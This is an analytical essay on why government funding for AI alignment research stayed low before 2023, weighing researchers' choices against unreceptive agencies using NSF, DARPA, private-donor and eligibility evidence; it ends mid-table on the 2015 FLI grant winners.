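# Did AI safety researchers' own choices keep government funding of alignment low before 2023?

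## What is to be explained, and the two explanations

AI alignment research is meant to ensure that very capable AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Before 2023, almost all of its funding was private, and no large government science funder had a programme dedicated to it. One explanation is that researchers could not apply for public grants, did not need to, or did not want to. The other is that government agencies did not want to fund the subject.

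How much public money went to alignment depends on how the term is defined. *AI Alignment* (2023), a standard survey of the field, defines alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, and lists its objectives as robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. These overlap heavily with what US agencies call trustworthy AI research, a broad category covering robustness, interpretability, fairness and privacy. A project to stop an image classifier from misreading a defaced road sign is trustworthy AI research and might also count as alignment under the survey's list, but it has nothing to do with a system capable enough to pursue an unintended goal against its operators' wishes. The researchers whose choices are in dispute worked on that second problem, so funding should be counted using this narrower definition.

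### Who did the work and who paid

The field's oldest organisation is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a handbook chapter by Campos and Schiff on the field's donors, says that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 under another name to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, and that it turned to the risks in 2005. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, according to *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), and the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened a centre at Berkeley in 2016. DeepMind, OpenAI and later Anthropic employed their own teams, and some people worked independently on small grants. The field was still small in 2021, when *AI Development for the Public Interest* described AI safety, the wider label that usually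 includes alignment, as a nascent research community with workshops at the big machine learning conferences but no independent conference.

Companies paid for their own safety teams. For nearly everyone else, the main source of funding was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, started funding AI safety in 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its grants to the field totaled $330 million by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by the MIT professor Max Tegmark, received a $10 million gift from Elon Musk in 2015.

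Much of the money and many of the staff came through the effective altruism community, whose members try to work out where a donation or a career does the most good. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an academic study of these circles, treats their forums, career advisers and researchers as one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Applicants to its funders therefore often wrote for readers who already accepted that the problem was real.

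The obvious public counterpart was the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US federal agency that funds basic research across the sciences. Its annual budget was roughly $8.5 billion at the start of 2022. It did not issue a call for proposals specifically on AI safety, with money set aside for them, until 2023.

### How a government science grant comes about

An agency first has to decide what the money is for. It may do this internally, or it may publish a request for information, a consultation on what it should fund. In January 2022, NSF was running one to find 2023 topics for its Convergence Accelerator programme, and members of the effective altruism community organised a joint response in favour of AI safety. *Action*, the forum post that launched the effort, quotes an email in which the researcher Shiri Dori-Hacohen says an earlier coordinated response had led NSF to pick disinformation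 as a topic for 2021, with $9 million to follow.

Once the agency has chosen a topic, it can issue a solicitation, under which proposals compete directly with one another during a limited period. Researchers can also apply without one. In the rules that applied from October 2021, NSF (2021) named broad standing programmes as its primary means of attracting proposals, and many of its programmes took them at any time of year. An alignment researcher could have sent an unsolicited proposal to a general AI programme in any year before 2023, so it is worth asking how the researchers behaved even when there was no dedicated call.

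Each NSF proposal has a principal investigator, the researcher who leads the project, but the investigator's employer submits it. The employer can be a university, research nonprofit or company in the United States. A person without such an employer cannot receive NSF money directly unless a particular solicitation allows it.

An NSF programme officer then reviews the proposal, usually along with three to ten outside experts in its field, according to *Chapter III* of NSF's rulebook. They judge its intellectual merit (its potential to advance knowledge) and its broader impacts (its potential to benefit society). The experts only advise, and the officer recommends an award or a refusal to a division director. Under NSF's guide to the process, the officer may consider whether a promising new area needs building up. A sympathetic officer therefore had some room to support alignment before any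 programme existed for it, but officers had no duty to do so.

Getting an NSF grant is slow, and rejection is common. NSF gives applicants at least 90 days to prepare, tries to decide within six months and generally issues awards to universities within 30 days after that, so about ten months can pass between a call for proposals and an award. Investigators submit an average of 2.3 proposals for each award they receive, and in 2020 only 36% of new investigators won their first award on their first attempt.

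### The two explanations

The researchers' choices explanation rests on three premises, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that few alignment researchers held posts that made them eligible for a government grant. The second is that private money was easier to get, so even eligible researchers had little reason to spend months on a federal proposal. The third is that some researchers distrusted government involvement, believing it would spoil the research or make the world more dangerous.

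Both the money premise and the distrust premise appear in replies to *Action*. One commenter counted at least four major groups of private funders with expert assessors, easy forms and quick decisions, all struggling to find enough good applicants, and said that NSF would take more than six months and might refuse. Oliver Habryka, who leads the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, thought NSF's entry would probably do net harm, partly because the people he knew who had taken government money seemed to regret it. These comments from a few people on a forum show that the motives existed in early 2022, but not how common they were.

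Members of the community still make the same diagnosis. In *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, SamuelK (2025) wrote of European money for AI safety, "We're not applying", and said that standard consultants were getting the contracts instead. This evidence comes from a later period, when far more public money was on offer, but it at least suggests that making money available is not enough to bring in applications.

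The unreceptive agencies explanation appears in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer. It says that federal agencies have a "limited appetite for alignment research", so most organisations turn to donors who worry about advanced AI. The article gives no figures for this and describes the situation in late 2025 or after, and Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving. Still, it suggests a plausible mechanism. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote the field off as "very fringe". NSF draws its reviewers from the experts in a proposal's field, so professors' low opinion of the subject could have led to low scores without any official deciding against it.

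Both sides accept that alignment research ran on private money, but they disagree about why. One explanation is that plentiful donations kept researchers from seeking public grants, and the other is that government agencies were unreceptive, so researchers turned to donors. Records of who funded what are equally consistent with both explanations.

### Breaking the number of grants into parts

A simple identity shows where each explanation would have to do its work:

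grants = researchers on the topic × share eligible × share of those who apply × share of applications funded

The figures below are invented, and assume one application per person.

| Case | Researchers | Eligible | Apply | Funded | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | one third | 10% | 20% | 0.7 |
| More people apply | 100 | one third | 60% | 20% | 4 |
| Agency funds twice the share | 100 | one third | 10% | 40% | 1.3 |
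| Both changes | 100 | one third | 60% | 40% | 8 |

Under the starting assumptions, a field of 100 people can expect less than one grant, even though the agency rejects nobody for working on alignment. Raising the application rate to 60% multiplies the expected number of grants by six, while doubling the success rate only doubles it. The researchers' behaviour matters more here only because the example assumes that so few of them apply. If 60% were already applying and the agency funded 2% of their proposals, the agency would be the bottleneck.

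Because the application rate and the success rate multiply, the share of the shortfall attributed to each depends on which is changed first. Going from 0.7 grants to 8 adds about 7.3. If the application rate rises first, it accounts for 3.3 of these, or 45%. If the success rate rises first, the application rate accounts for 6.7, or 91%. It is safer to give the changes as ratios, sixfold for the application rate and twofold for the success rate, than to divide up the total.

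The number of researchers on the topic is not fixed either. Some academics who do not work on alignment would propose to do so if an agency offered money, but an agency cannot see how many there are until it makes the offer. Private donors did not reach such people easily. *A part of the system's apology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to convey how weird the movement's funding sounds to most academics, if they hear of it at all. Private money was easier to get for people already inside the community, but an ordinary professor may have found a normal government call easier. An agency that never issued one kept the first term of the identity small.

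### Discouraged applicants

Labour economists have long known that people who expect no job offers stop looking, and so drop out of the unemployment count. Research grants have the same problem. A researcher will apply, roughly, when

chance of success × value of the grant over the next best source > cost of applying

An unreceptive agency lowers a researcher's chance of winning a grant. Plentiful private money and distrust both lower the grant's value relative to the next best source of funding. In each case the researcher does not apply, so an outside observer cannot tell the cases apart.

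Applying for a government grant takes enough time that researchers' expectations of success matter. *AI safety orgs should apply for government grants*, an appeal from inside the community, cites a US study of astronomers and psychologists in which the average proposal took 116 hours of the principal investigator's time and 55 hours of co-investigators' time. With a one in five chance of success, that comes to 855 hours of work for each grant won. At one in twenty it is 3,420 hours, and a sensible researcher who could fill in a two-page form for a private funder would do that instead. The appeal also warns that alignment projects will look weird to officials whose first awards in the area have gone to other kinds of work. Someone who doesn't apply for that reason has made a choice, but it rests on a belief about the agency that may be correct.

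Some NSF solicitations ask for a short preliminary proposal, after which NSF may officially "encourage" or "discourage" a full one. The advice is not binding, so a researcher who gives up after a "discourage" has formally chosen not to submit. Researchers can also discuss an idea with programme staff beforehand, and if they give up after a cool response on the telephone, there is no proposal on record.

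The public can count alignment grants, but it cannot readily tell whether researchers seldom applied or applied often and were declined. NSF releases successful proposals on request, whereas it sends the reviews of a declined proposal to its investigator. A dedicated call for proposals helps somewhat to distinguish the two cases, because it raises the expected chance of success without changing researchers' private alternatives or any distrust of government.

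### Choice and circumstance

Even a low eligible share does not show whether researchers' own choices were responsible. A researcher without a university post may have chosen something else over a post within reach, or may have had no post open to them.

Testimony supports both explanations. Transformer describes researchers who went to nonprofits to avoid the institutional baggage of universities. It also reports the reasons people outside academia gave Krueger for not publishing at the usual machine learning venues: they were too busy, they did not know how to write such papers, and everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Academic jobs depend on publications, so these habits made such jobs harder to get. On the other side, *Diary of a Doomer* describes a phase in which students wanted to work on alignment and their professors called it a waste of time, a conversation its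 author had half a dozen times at every AI conference. Campos and Schiff add that early donors had to back people without the usual signals of credibility, because the field had no established university programmes or credentials.

Both explanations will apply to many careers. A student who leaves on a private grant after a supervisor rejects the topic has chosen to go, but had poor options. NSF accepted proposals from research nonprofits as well as universities, and urged people without an affiliation to find one, so lacking a professorship did not by itself make a researcher at MIRI ineligible.

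## How much government money reached alignment research

Before 2023, US agencies spent tens of millions of dollars a year on making AI systems reliable, explainable and hard to fool. Very little of this seems to have gone to people trying to stop highly capable systems from pursuing unintended goals.

### NSF computing grants

NSF has not published a total for trustworthy AI, so analysts at the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy group, estimated one. Their report, *Trust Issues*, covers grants from NSF's computing directorate (CISE) in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. The analysts searched NSF's award database for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision". They kept the search broad to miss few AI grants, and it returned about 1,000 awards a year, many of them not about AI. They drew 100 at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts, and sorted the grants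 by main purpose. They used one category for each of the four parts of trustworthy AI, with safety placed under robustness. They classed the other AI grants as either improving AI's capabilities or applying AI to another field, and set aside the non-AI grants.

They estimated that about 10–15% of the directorate's AI money went to trustworthy AI each year. Robustness received about 6%, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. Privacy's share grew quickly, from 0.1% to about 5% according to the study's summary, but from under 1% to over 6% according to its main text. Including grants with trustworthy AI as a secondary aim brings the five-year share to roughly 18%.

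The study had no category for alignment. Its example of a robustness grant is a project on training data that would teach a vision model useful patterns instead of spurious ones. Its example of an interpretability grant is a project to find out which résumé features raise the score a ranking algorithm gives. A grant for alignment research would probably have fallen under robustness and safety, so the 6% is closer to a ceiling on alignment's share than to an estimate.

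The yearly figures are rough. The analysts removed the non-AI grants after drawing the sample, so each year's percentages rest on fewer than 100 grants, and a 2% share could come from one or two awards. Even if all 100 sampled grants had been AI grants of equal size and the true share had been 12%, about 19 in 20 yearly estimates would fall anywhere between roughly 6% and 18% by chance alone. Real grants vary in size, which makes the spread wider.

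The study found no trend in the overall share, but a sample this small could easily miss one. If robustness, interpretability and fairness together stayed at about 10% while privacy rose from under 1% to over 6%, the total should have risen from about 11% to 16%. The five-year averages are more reliable than the yearly figures.

The analysts warn that their sorting relied on individual judgment and that abstracts may leave out aims described in the full proposals. The second problem matters more for alignment than for fairness or privacy, because an applicant who expected reviewers to find alignment odd had a reason to describe a project as robustness research and leave alignment out of the abstract.

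These percentages come from a sample of one NSF directorate, CISE, and may not hold for the rest of NSF. Other directorates may well spend more of their AI money on applications in their own sciences. The Federation puts AI research across NSF at nearly $800 million a year, so trustworthy AI would receive $80–120 million only if the 10–15% share held in every directorate. If CISE accounted for half the total, which is only an assumption, it spent $40–60 million a year on trustworthy AI and about $24 million on robustness.

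NSF spent only around $20 million a year on programmes devoted to trustworthy AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists. CISE, NSF's main funder of AI, probably spent more than $200 million a year on the subject. If so, some of the money for trustworthy AI must have come through CISE's general programmes. Academics who worked on robustness could evidently win NSF grants without a dedicated call.

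### Defence research programmes

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious research for the US military, started three dedicated programmes on problems close to alignment between 2017 and 2019.

DARPA's Explainable AI program ran from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* that it aimed to create AI systems that users could understand and trust to the right degree. This meant building models that were easier to explain, designing interfaces to present the explanations, and studying the psychology of effective explanations.

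In August 2017, DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, a programme for driverless vehicles, drones and other machines that learn (DARPA, 2017). Existing methods of testing and certification worked only for systems that did not learn and that operated in well-understood surroundings. The programme aimed to develop formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a system meets a written specification, and to build monitors that would detect when conditions no longer matched the training data.

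The third programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), dealt with attackers who manipulate what a system sees, such as by defacing a road sign. DARPA (2019) called this an "acute safety challenge". DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD for fiscal 2024 but no more in its 2025 budget proposal, because the work was ending.

The table gives the programmes' budgets in millions of dollars by fiscal year.

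| Programme | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | 11.1 | 17.4 | 18.8 | 26.1 |
| Assured Autonomy | – | 15.7 | 17.5 | 25.6 |
| GARD | – | – | 6.1 | 17.2 |

The 2017 figure comes from DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018), a document supporting its budget request. The later figures come from DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) for the first two programmes and its *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) for GARD.

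Some of this money went to university researchers. *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*, an announcement from UMIACS, a computing institute at the University of Maryland, describes a GARD project there. The team planned to build better defences and prove mathematically that they would stop certain attacks.

DARPA's interest continued to the end of the period. In July 2020 its acting director, Peter Highnam, spoke of "a major issue with the robustness of these technologies", and Breaking Defense's *DARPA Eyes More 2022 Funds To Improve AI Reliability* (2020) reported that the agency wanted to spend more on the problem. In June 2022 DARPA invited proposals for combining machine learning with symbolic reasoning to make AI systems "robust, assured, and, therefore, trustworthy".

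Such work was less common across the defence budget. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, a report by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, found that only 11 of 287 research components related to AI mentioned the word "trust", as did 18 of 789 related to autonomy. Drawing on the same assessment, Defense One's *Will Commanders Trust Their New AI Weapons and Tools?* (2020) argued that most of the military's research programmes in these areas did not mention safety or security. However, counting a word will miss some relevant projects. DARPA's 2019 budget entry for GARD does not use the word "trust", although the programme was entirely about making AI harder to deceive.

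All three DARPA programmes dealt with dangers that came from outside the system's own goals. Explainable AI was for users who could not tell why a system had reached its conclusion, Assured Autonomy was for surroundings that differed from those in training, and GARD was for enemies tampering with the input. DARPA came closest to the language of alignment in a fourth programme, Human-Machine Symbiosis, which had $8.6 million in 2019. The programme was meant to create "human-aligned agent technologies", by which DARPA meant software that would learn to help individual operators with planning.

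### Whether neighbouring research counts

Research that isn't aimed at alignment can still help with it. Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) that academics in neighbouring fields might be contributing about as much as the dedicated community, even if each unit of their work was worth far less. He thought perhaps a third of that community's work was done at universities, and he left that third out of the academic total to avoid double counting.

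Leech estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. To find the share of their work relevant to alignment, he used a formula:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

SR is the relevant share. C is the share of AI work that aims at greater capabilities, and S is the share that aims at the safety of existing systems. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that also helps with the safety of existing systems, and SL is the fraction of that safety work that carries over to very advanced ones. The first term accounts for research that serves both purposes. For example, fixing a system that breaks whenever its input is noisy makes it both more useful and safer.

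With invented values of 90,000 academics, C at 70%, S at 2%, CS at 5% and SL at 10%, the formula gives a relevant share of 0.55%, or 495 people. Leech treated neighbouring work as 80% less effective than work aimed directly at the problem, which leaves the equivalent of 99 dedicated researchers. Leech cites a review of the field that covered about 110 researchers who published in 2019, so the two groups would be about the same size.

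Both terms of the formula contain SL, so the result is proportional to it. If SL is 1% instead of 10%, the estimate falls from 99 researchers to 10. Nobody has measured this fraction, and Leech did not claim to know it. He had high confidence that the academic contribution was notable but low confidence in his estimates, and he later commented that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

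Leech's better evidence is a list of academic ideas that alignment researchers took up. Two examples are inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from how they behave, and adversarial training, which exposes a model to inputs chosen to make it fail. He also noted that methods for seeing inside a model were a core part of 6 of the 11 alignment proposals in a recent summary, and that the Stanford Center for AI Safety worked on many relevant topics without mentioning alignment.

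The main objection in the replies was that people rarely solve a problem they are not working on. A commenter called Buck gave Leech's view about a 30% chance of being roughly right, but thought that alignment "probably requires really focused attention". He credited the dedicated community with about 70% of the total value. To produce that share in the invented example, the discount would have to be about 90% instead of 80%. Another commenter thought that research on a relevant topic might be 10% less useful if done without alignment in mind, but would not have been too surprised if the figure were 98%. At 98%, the 495 academics are again worth only 10 dedicated researchers.

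In another reply, the critic discussed formal methods, the approach at the centre of DARPA's Assured Autonomy. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, the critic argued, but nobody knew how to write a specification for "is aligned" or "doesn't manipulate us". When another commenter pointed out that leading universities were combining formal methods with AI safety, the critic replied that the methods might become useful once someone had solved the specification problem. Engineers can already write a specification for a drone that must stay inside a boundary, so the same research could succeed for DARPA without advancing alignment.

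The other reply concerned explainable AI. Its author believed that at least 90% of explainability research had very little value for understanding how models work inside, and that much of it aimed to increase users' trust without checking whether the trust was warranted. DARPA had the better goal of getting users to trust systems appropriately, but an explanation can help an operator decide when to rely on a system without revealing what the system is trying to do.

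These opinions come from a forum whose members mostly belonged to the dedicated community and had reason to think its work was special. Still, the objections about specifications and explanations concern specific steps that the neighbouring research had not taken. A low value of SL is therefore more plausible for formal methods and explainability than for techniques such as inverse reinforcement learning, which deals with a system's goals directly.

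The same difference in definition produces very different publication counts. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Georgetown data project ETO, used a machine learning model to identify about 45,000 articles on AI safety, security and related concerns published between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. That averages 7,500 a year, though the early years had fewer because output grew by 312% over the period. The review that Leech cites found about 50 paper-sized pieces of work from the dedicated community in 2019.

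### Public and private money compared

Estimates of private spending on alignment before 2023 are patchy and usually labelled as AI safety spending. Seb Farquhar's total, which Leech quotes, is $9.09 million for about 2017. It is a narrow count because it leaves out people who worked on verification or transparency for other reasons. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that the effective altruism community spent about $40 million in 2019, and the philosopher Toby Ord gave a range of $10–50 million for 2020.

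| Year | Private spending on AI safety | Three DARPA programmes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about $9m | $11m |
| 2019 | about $40m | $42m |
| 2020 | $10–50m | $69m (requested) |

Three DARPA programmes alone had about as much money as all private donors gave in 2017 and 2019. If CISE accounted for half of NSF's AI spending, NSF would add $40–60 million a year, bringing public money to roughly twice the private total in 2019. These comparisons are approximate because federal fiscal years begin in October and the private estimates differ in what they include.

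Private money then grew quickly. In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave about $73 million to AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $7 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, gave about $5 million. The FTX Future Fund committed around $32 million more by August, but its parent company went bankrupt that November, so some recipients never got the money or had to return it. The total is between $85 million and $117 million, depending on how much of the FTX money is counted. It is slightly overstated because Open Philanthropy also supported the Long-Term Future Fund, so some money is counted twice. It excludes companies' spending on their own safety teams, which was perhaps another $30 million a year by 2023.

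Annual totals for donors can be misleading, because a foundation may count the whole of a multi-year grant in the year of the award. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy gave Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley $11 million to cover five years. This affects comparisons between single years more than comparisons over longer periods.

Estimates of government spending on alignment itself are only rough guesses. The lowest, about $220,000 a year, covers only academics with ties to the effective altruism community. The highest, $64 million, includes related research by everyone else. A cautious middle figure is about $1 million a year. The range is so wide mainly because people disagree about how much robustness research carries over to alignment. Someone who thinks a tenth of it does will get a far higher figure than someone who thinks almost none does.

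Counting research by its usefulness to alignment is the right way to measure how neglected alignment was. On that question, Leech's argument suggests that counting only donors' grants understates the total effort. The narrow definition is still better for judging whether researchers' own choices kept government funding low, because the academics in Leech's model were not avoiding public funders. Many of them applied, and NSF and DARPA together paid for a large amount of research on robustness and explanation.

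Public funding was substantial on the broad count, so there is no shortfall to attribute to researchers' choices or unreceptive agencies. On the narrow count, government supplied perhaps $1 million a year while private donors spent tens of millions. The broader funding still matters to the dispute because an alignment researcher with an eligible employer could have competed for some of it by proposing a project on robustness or interpretability.

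## Whether alignment researchers could apply for government grants

Many alignment researchers before 2023 could not have led a government grant because they were students, worked in a country the funder did not cover, or had no employer to apply for them. But eligibility rules excluded fewer people than the explanation based on researchers' choices implies. When a private funder invited proposals in 2015, it received about 300.

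### Who could hold a grant

Because employers submit NSF proposals, whether a researcher could lead one depended largely on their job. Universities submitted proposals for their faculty, and NSF's rules advised graduate students to work as research assistants to professors instead of submitting their own. Some NSF divisions supported doctoral research, but a faculty member had to submit the proposal. The rules had no separate category for postdocs. Universities decide which of their staff may lead a proposal, and many reserve the role for faculty.

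NSF held unsolicited proposals from companies to a stricter standard than those from universities or research nonprofits. A company's project had to be nationally important, draw on special resources or be especially good.

NSF rarely funded foreign organisations directly. In joint projects, it normally paid only for the American part. To get money for a foreign partner, the applicant had to explain why funders in the partner's country could not pay and what the partner could offer that Americans could not. Researchers at Oxford, or at DeepMind in London, therefore mostly could not get NSF funding. Location still mattered in 2023, when a commenter on *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a forum post announcing NSF's dedicated call, asked why "they need to be in the US".

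| Researcher's position | Route to an NSF grant |
|---|---|
| Professor at a US university | University submits the proposal |
| Graduate student at a US university | Works on a professor's grant |
| Employee of a US research nonprofit | Nonprofit submits the proposal |
| Employee of a US company | Company submits, but faces a higher bar |
| Researcher at a foreign university | Joins an American project, usually without NSF money |
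| Independent researcher | Joins an eligible organisation, or finds a call open to individuals |

An independent researcher could therefore join an organisation or apply alone, but either took some effort. The organisation had to meet federal rules on accounting and audits, which a small informal group could not easily do. Researchers who stayed independent had to contact an NSF programme officer before preparing a proposal.

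In Britain, the research councils paid universities and approved research institutes, and generally expected the lead applicant to hold a post at lecturer level or above. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual researchers' projects, also paid through a host institution. The host had to employ or engage the researcher for the length of the grant, but the post did not have to be permanent. A researcher on a short contract might therefore have had a better chance with the ERC, if the host agreed to extend the contract.

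### How many researchers qualified

The field was so small that few people would have applied even under a generous eligibility rule. Leech collected several headcounts in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*.

| Source of the count | People | Who it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, 2017 | fewer than 100 | People working on how to make AI safe |
| Alignment Forum, late 2018 to 2020 | 94 | People who had posted on this research site, at least 37 of them full-time |
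| Review of 2019 publications | about 110 | Researchers who published that year |
| 80,000 Hours discussion group, 2020 | 400 | Almost entirely junior people |
| AI Watch, last large update in 2018 | 778 | Also inactive people and those working on other extreme risks |

None of these counts separates professors from students. Leech guessed that a third of the work took place at universities. If the work was spread evenly among the 110 people who published in 2019, about 37 of them were at universities. If between a quarter and a half of those 37 were faculty, the field had about 9 to 18 professors worldwide. Some of them worked in Britain and could not have led an NSF project.

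The third is therefore a poor guide to how many people were eligible. It includes students and postdocs, which inflates it, but leaves out staff at American nonprofits, who could apply through their employers.

A shortage of professors limits the number of grants more than the number of people those grants can support. If nine professors each submitted one proposal a year and won a fifth of the time, they would receive about two grants a year. If each grant paid two students for three years, about 11 students would have government support at any one time, a tenth of the field in 2019. Eligibility rules alone would have kept public funding small, but not close to zero.

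Supervisors were the obstacle for many students. Leech thought the field lacked senior people who could guide and train juniors. In a reply to Leech, the commenter Buck said that most people doing safety research in academia had advisers "who don't have very smart thoughts on long term AI alignment". These advisers were eligible for grants and could have used them to hire students, but they would first have had to write a proposal on the student's topic and defend it to reviewers.

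### Three organisations

Researchers at MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI worked for different kinds of employers, so they had different access to public money.

MIRI was eligible to apply to NSF, but its tax records for four separate years show no government money. Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofits' tax data, lists all of MIRI's contributions in 2014 ($1.2 million) and 2018 ($5.5 million) as coming from non-government sources. Intellispect, a similar site, lists no government grants in what appear to be 2021 and 2022, when MIRI received $25.8 million and $1.6 million from other sources.

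Tax returns record what an organisation received, so they cannot show whether MIRI applied for government grants and was rejected. MIRI could certainly write a research proposal, since it won $299,310 in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, including $250,000 for workshops and a few person-years of research over three years. NSF would have required more paperwork, and probably more publications than MIRI wanted to produce. Leech's count of the field's output in 2019 had to leave out MIRI's private research, and outside reviewers could not have given MIRI credit for it either.

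FHI was part of a university and won public money. Its first major project was ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of the institute's longest-serving researchers. The staff delivered what the grant required and tried to protect time for the questions that interested them more. Sandberg quotes a comment that FHI lacked private donations and so had to "chase academic funding pots", which forced it to do less relevant work.

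Sandberg says that 60% of FHI's income from 2005 to 2016 came from Oxford's Martin School, 20% from the insurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. Those shares total 100% without ENHANCE, so the breakdown must omit at least some public grants.

FHI's largest public award came from the European Research Council. Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (August 2015) announced an Advanced Grant to Nick Bostrom, FHI's director. His project sought a better guide to decisions than the precautionary principle, which urges caution until scientists understand a danger. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists Oxford as the host institution and three planned case studies: geoengineering, biotechnology that could be misused, and "automation and machine intelligence".

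Some of this money went to work close to alignment. CORDIS's *Uncertainty and Precaution* lists 14 publications from the project, four of them with AI or superintelligence in the title. Three of the four are about policy: how open AI developers should be, what good policy on superintelligence would require, and how to share the profits of advanced AI. The fourth, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, is about what form very capable AI might take, which bears more directly on how to control it. The list also includes a paper on decision theory that Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, co-wrote. The project also held a workshop on "value alignment of advanced AI", according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*.

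If a third of the €2 million went to the machine intelligence case study, the ERC spent about €120,000 a year on it over the five and a half years from the announcement to the last reporting period. Narrow alignment work would have received only part of that. Still, a public funder supported a philosopher who openly named machine intelligence as a possible catastrophe. He presented it as one example within a broader question about uncertainty, and his post met the ERC's requirements.

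Few of his colleagues were in the same position. Sandberg writes that FHI hired researchers on contracts of two or three years and offered only about 30% of them an extension. Someone with 18 months left could hardly promise to lead a three-year project. Because FHI belonged to the philosophy faculty, it also found it nearly impossible to make senior appointments in other disciplines. This was a particular problem for alignment, because computer scientists were the people most likely to impress a computer science funder. Even long service did not bring a faculty post. REF's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, part of a national assessment of British research, describes Sandberg as a research fellow since 2005.

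From 2020 FHI could not seek new money because the faculty froze its fundraising and hiring. Administration was already slow. By Sandberg's account, FHI staff had to read and write 308 emails to get one small grant into their account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Neither the researchers nor any government agency chose the freeze, but Sandberg accepts part of the blame, saying that FHI had put too little effort into its relations with the university.

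The Berkeley centre could apply for federal grants through its founder, Stuart Russell, who was a professor at an American university. The centre's students could work on his grants, which was the arrangement NSF recommended. Russell was also willing to write a proposal on alignment when asked, and his project on learning human values was among the grant winners in 2015. Any shortage of federal money for alignment at Berkeley must therefore have come from the centre's other funding, its attitude to government or the agencies' attitude to its work.

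### The 2015 competition

The Future of Life Institute's grant competition is the best available test of how many researchers would have responded to a dedicated call for proposals. It was private, so the response did not depend on researchers' trust in government. Open Philanthropy called it the first set of grants to explicitly seek mainstream academic work on AI safety.

*Request for proposals for Musk/FLI grants* reproduces the call, which covered computer science, law, economics, ethics, policy and education. The call excluded work with the standard goal of making AI more capable, and gave priority to research that would keep AI beneficial even if it came to greatly exceed current abilities. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $500,000 for up to three years. In *AI grant results*, Tegmark (2015) reported about 300 applications requesting a total of about $100 million. He invited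 roughly the best quarter to submit full proposals.

The Future of Life Institute chose 37 teams and planned to give them about $7 million, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. It funded about one application in eight and 7% of the total amount requested. The largest award went to a joint centre run by Oxford and Cambridge, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). That award was $1.5 million, which left an average of about $150,000 for each of the other teams.

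Three hundred applications is a lot for a field that 80,000 Hours put at fewer than 100 people two years later. Even if each of those people had applied, at least two-thirds of the applications would have come from outside the field. GiveWell, the charity evaluator then running Open Philanthropy, disclosed its staff's ties to applicants in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). It listed five people associated with FHI, two proposals from MIRI and two from the Centre for Effective Altruism. Together these made up about 3% of the total, a rough estimate of the share from inside the field. The real share was probably higher, since the list covered only applicants with ties to GiveWell's staff.

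However, entering the first round took little work. Applicants submitted 300 to 1,000 words, a draft budget and short biographies. Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong member, replied to the call that he was unsure whether the research suited him, but that he might apply and decide later because it "doesn't commit me to anything yet". He applied and reached the second round. The number of applicants invited to write full proposals, about 75, is therefore a better guide to how many would have completed a government application, though reviewers also reduced that number by turning applicants away.

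The first-round applications impressed Open Philanthropy's staff overall. They concluded that $6 million would leave promising projects without funding, and added $1,186,000. But GiveWell also reported "significantly fewer very strong proposals" than the institute's estimate had implied. Some applicants from leading institutions withdrew strong proposals between rounds. GiveWell never learned why, but suspected that the grants were too small for the effort involved, partly because the institute had told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. A government call with larger grants might have kept these applicants.

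#### How many proposed alignment research

The institute did not publish the rejected applications, so the winning projects are the best evidence of what people proposed. The ten projects whose leaders' names come first alphabetically are a convenient sample.

| Kind of project | Leaders |
|---|---|
| Alignment in the narrow sense | Christiano, Evans, Fallenstein |
| Borderline | Conitzer |
| Making AI systems reliable | Aiken, Dietterich, Ermon |
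| Law, forecasting and strategy | Asaro, Baum, Cotton-Barratt |

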